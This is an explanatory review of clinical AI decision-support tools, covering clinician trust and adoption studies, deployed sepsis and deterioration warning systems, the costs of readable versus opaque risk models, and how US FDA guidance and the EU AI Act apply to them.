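The HIV mock-up had no running model behind it, and its risk levels were illustrative. The study therefore shows how staff expect to use explanations, which may differ from how they would use them in a clinic.

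### Why staff leave accurate tools unused

*Clinicians' Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator* (Choudhury, Asan and Medow, 2022) is a study of a tool that was already part of a Wisconsin hospital's record system. The tool recommends how many units of red blood cells will bring a patient's haemoglobin to a chosen target. Earlier reports found that more than 96% of transfusions prescribed with its help reached the target, but clinicians often rejected its advice.

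Ten regular users described their experience with the calculator. Several liked that it did the arithmetic and reminded them of the guidelines. Others complained about extra clicks or having to work out how to bypass it before they could order blood. Some had used it for children or people with sickle cell disease, groups it was not designed for, and thought less of it when it performed badly.

Even accurate advice does not change decisions if people follow it only when they already agree with it. Users typically trusted the calculator when its advice matched their own judgement or the patient was straightforward. When its advice differed from their judgement, they usually asked a senior colleague or followed their own view, although a few remembered reconsidering and giving one unit instead of two.

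A readable model would not remove the extra clicks. It could help prevent use on patients outside the tool's scope, because software can check explicit conditions such as age and diagnosis before it shows anything. Choudhury and colleagues recommend warning users about such patients or disabling the tool for them. They interviewed only people who had used the calculator at least weekly for a year or more, so clinicians who had stopped using it may have had different reasons.

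Staff can also stop using a tool as a shift goes on. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

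The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it for a patient at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. The odds were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors may have been choosing the cases in which it helped most.

Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the whole study. Yesil attributes this to fatigue during shifts, but every week includes both early and late shift hours, so a decline over four weeks needs another explanation. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool was useful for. Use of a list of patient groups could easily decline in the same way if doctors had to open the list separately.

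### Trust that does not depend on accuracy

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI in 16 written scenarios that varied in eight ways. A familiar interface had the largest effect on trust, with a coefficient of 0.71, followed by agreement among colleagues (0.64) and explainability (0.63). Stated accuracy had a coefficient of only 0.10.

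Three of the eight features concerned outcomes: accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. Together they made up 19.7% of the total effect, and the other five made up 80.3%. The five would have made up 62.5% if all eight had mattered equally, so only part of the imbalance is due to their greater number. The effect of accuracy also depends on how much it varied between scenarios, since a rise from 85% to 90% should matter less than a rise from 60% to 95%.

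Each of the three strongest influences can be present when a tool is wrong. A hospital can put a less accurate new model behind a familiar screen without staff noticing. Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, as they did in some of the laboratory experiments.

Agreement among colleagues is useful evidence only if they have checked the tool separately. Suppose one doctor tries it on five patients, finds it right each time and recommends it to nine colleagues, who adopt it without testing it themselves. A new doctor then sees ten satisfied users, but their agreement is based on the same five patients. A tool that is wrong for one patient in five has a 33% chance of being right for all five.

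Clinicians have some reason to discount stated accuracy. The Xie score for COVID-19 ranked British patients much less accurately than its developers reported. Local results would be a sounder basis for trust than a developer's figure or how the tool looks on screen.

The AICare system displays a patient's risk over time, the main contributing factors, a comparison with other patients and a recommendation written by a language model. Its designers had dropped the idea of a fixed risk score after clinicians objected that it showed nothing about how the illness had developed. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians. Participants reported less mental effort and more confidence when using it, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A study of 16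 people could miss a small improvement in accuracy. If there was none, the extra confidence could do harm by making doctors less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Senior clinicians took slightly longer with AICare because they questioned its reasoning more, while junior clinicians used it mainly to organise their analysis. Hospitals should therefore not assume that a richer display will save everyone time.

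In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians at an online psychiatric clinic in Denmark would rely on a model for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, provided that a separate safeguard flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted continuing evidence of the model's performance. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions but reported little support for dealing with errors. Hospitals therefore have to keep checking a tool after approving it, because staff may treat that approval as proof that it works.

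### What deployed warning systems have achieved

The Epic Sepsis Model gave hospitals a single score for each patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold studied, the model would have raised alerts for 18% of patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

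TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, had better results. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) report in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (2022), the same team studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

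The 3.3 points could overstate what TREWS contributed, because those quick responses were not assigned at random. A doctor may confirm an alert sooner when the signs are obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances even without the alert.

A later trial avoided this problem by randomising hospital units. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) tested CONCERN, which predicts deterioration partly from how nurses keep records. Nurses check a patient more often when they are worried, so an extra set of vital signs at 3 a.m. can be a warning even if every reading is normal. Across 60,893 hospital encounters, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in units with CONCERN, and stays were 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, perhaps because staff recognised more patients who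 needed it. A hospital that changed its rules on how often to record vital signs would have to recheck the model.

Some recent systems do not depend on a doctor opening a screen. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which alerts automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The alerts were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team. Such alerts move work to the response team, so a hospital also needs to count how many of the extra visits were to patients who needed help.

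Another system gives triage nurses its estimate when they assign a priority to each arriving patient, a decision they already have to make. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) describes Taylor and colleagues' evaluation of the tool. Nurses using it identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

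*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes the largest of the 2026 designs, a randomised study of 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital between September 2025 and April 2026. Doctors treated one group as usual and the other with OrthoPilot, which used records, images, laboratory results and vital signs to support decisions from diagnosis to rehabilitation. One outcome was bed turnover, which is hard to attribute to either group in a single hospital because a bed that one patient leaves early is available to patients in both. The study also compares the whole package of support with usual care, so it cannot separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the evidence shown with it. The same is true of the other systems in this section, so their results do not show whether readable or opaque models work better.

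### What each approach costs to run

Studies of these tools seldom report running costs, but the staff time needed for data entry can be estimated from how each tool works. Data entry takes almost no staff time if the software reads every measurement from the electronic record. Filling in the 15-variable GroupFasterRisk card by hand might take 75 seconds a patient at five seconds a variable, or nearly 40 minutes a day on a ward of 30. Entering CohortNet's 63 measurements over 48 hours by hand would be impractical. A readable card that can be filled in by hand still works when the computers are down, but an opaque model does not.

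Missing inputs are easier to handle when the rule is explicit. If a patient has slow breathing and high urea nitrogen but no carbon dioxide result, the software can report that a high result would place the patient in the group of 125, so the doctor knows which test matters. An opaque model usually fills in a value or treats the missing result as a separate category, and a doctor may not notice. Developers can add a warning about missing data to either kind of tool, but an opaque model's warning will not show how the missing result would change the score unless they also recalculate the score for several possible values.

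The need to keep death rates up to date partly favours the opaque model, because small patient groups gain new members slowly. Recounting deaths in a group with fixed cut-offs takes only a database query, but a year of new patients may be too few for a precise rate. If Patient A's groups come from MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012, the group of 125 gained about 11 patients a year and the group of 2,188 gained about 190. Four deaths among 11 new patients would give a 95% interval for the death rate of 15% to 65%. With 190 new patients in the larger group, the interval would be roughly 23% to 36%.

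A hospital can recalibrate a single risk score with one adjustment, as the GroupFasterRisk team did for eICU, and can calculate that adjustment from all its patients. Updating hundreds of separate group rates needs far more data. The hospital could pool several years of data for the small groups, but their rates would then take longer to reflect better treatment.

Rerunning the search takes even more work because it can change the groups themselves. Clinicians would have to repeat their review, which could take each of them several hours. Staff would also have to learn the new list, and they could not interpret an old note that a patient matched a certain group unless the hospital had kept the earlier definition.

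Keeping the group definitions fixed and updating only the rates until accuracy clearly falls takes less work. The definitions are harder to keep fixed in CohortNet, because retraining can move the boundary of "low respiratory rate" without changing the label on the screen. Retraining an opaque score is less disruptive because staff still see one number, but they may not realise that it comes from a different model. Either tool should store its version with every result.

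Pattern cohorts have their clearest advantage over opaque scores when someone has to explain a decision. A doctor can tell a colleague that 46 of 125 earlier patients with the same three abnormal readings died, and the colleague can check those readings. With an opaque score, the doctor can report the estimate and the model's past accuracy, but can't explain how the estimate was calculated.

Doctors still need to be careful when talking to a patient or family, who may reasonably ask whether the earlier patients were the same age or received the same treatment. The doctor may also have to explain why another matching group has a death rate of 12.1%. A doctor who used CohortNet's combined estimate of 61% would also have to explain why it is higher than any of the group rates.

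### What US law requires

In the United States, a hospital can buy an opaque model that the FDA has authorised as a medical device. Readability matters more when a developer wants to keep its software outside device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

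The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, interprets that condition without requiring a readable model. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the tool's purpose, inputs, logic or methods, the data used to develop it and the validation results. The tool should also alert clinicians to relevant missing data. A short rule list can meet this condition easily. A neural network may also meet it if its developer gives clinicians enough information to judge each recommendation for themselves.

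A readable tool can still fall outside the exemption. The guidance treats software for urgent decisions as a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its basis. This would probably include a display of Patient A's groups designed to prompt immediate escalation. Another condition excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from monitoring equipment, and the FDA counts a series of repeated measurements as a pattern. CohortNet uses 48 hours of vital signs, so this condition could exclude it.

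### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Most software for guiding diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance and disregard its output. The Act does not require a readable model, because a developer could meet these duties with an opaque model, good documentation and suitable training for users.

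Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The hospital would have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not every step of the model's calculation. The right covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage. It does not cover tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, such as many that predict deterioration on a ward.

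The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to systems on that list from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that timetable, neither set of duties applies yet in December 2026. Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it refers to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, has applied since 2 August 2026.
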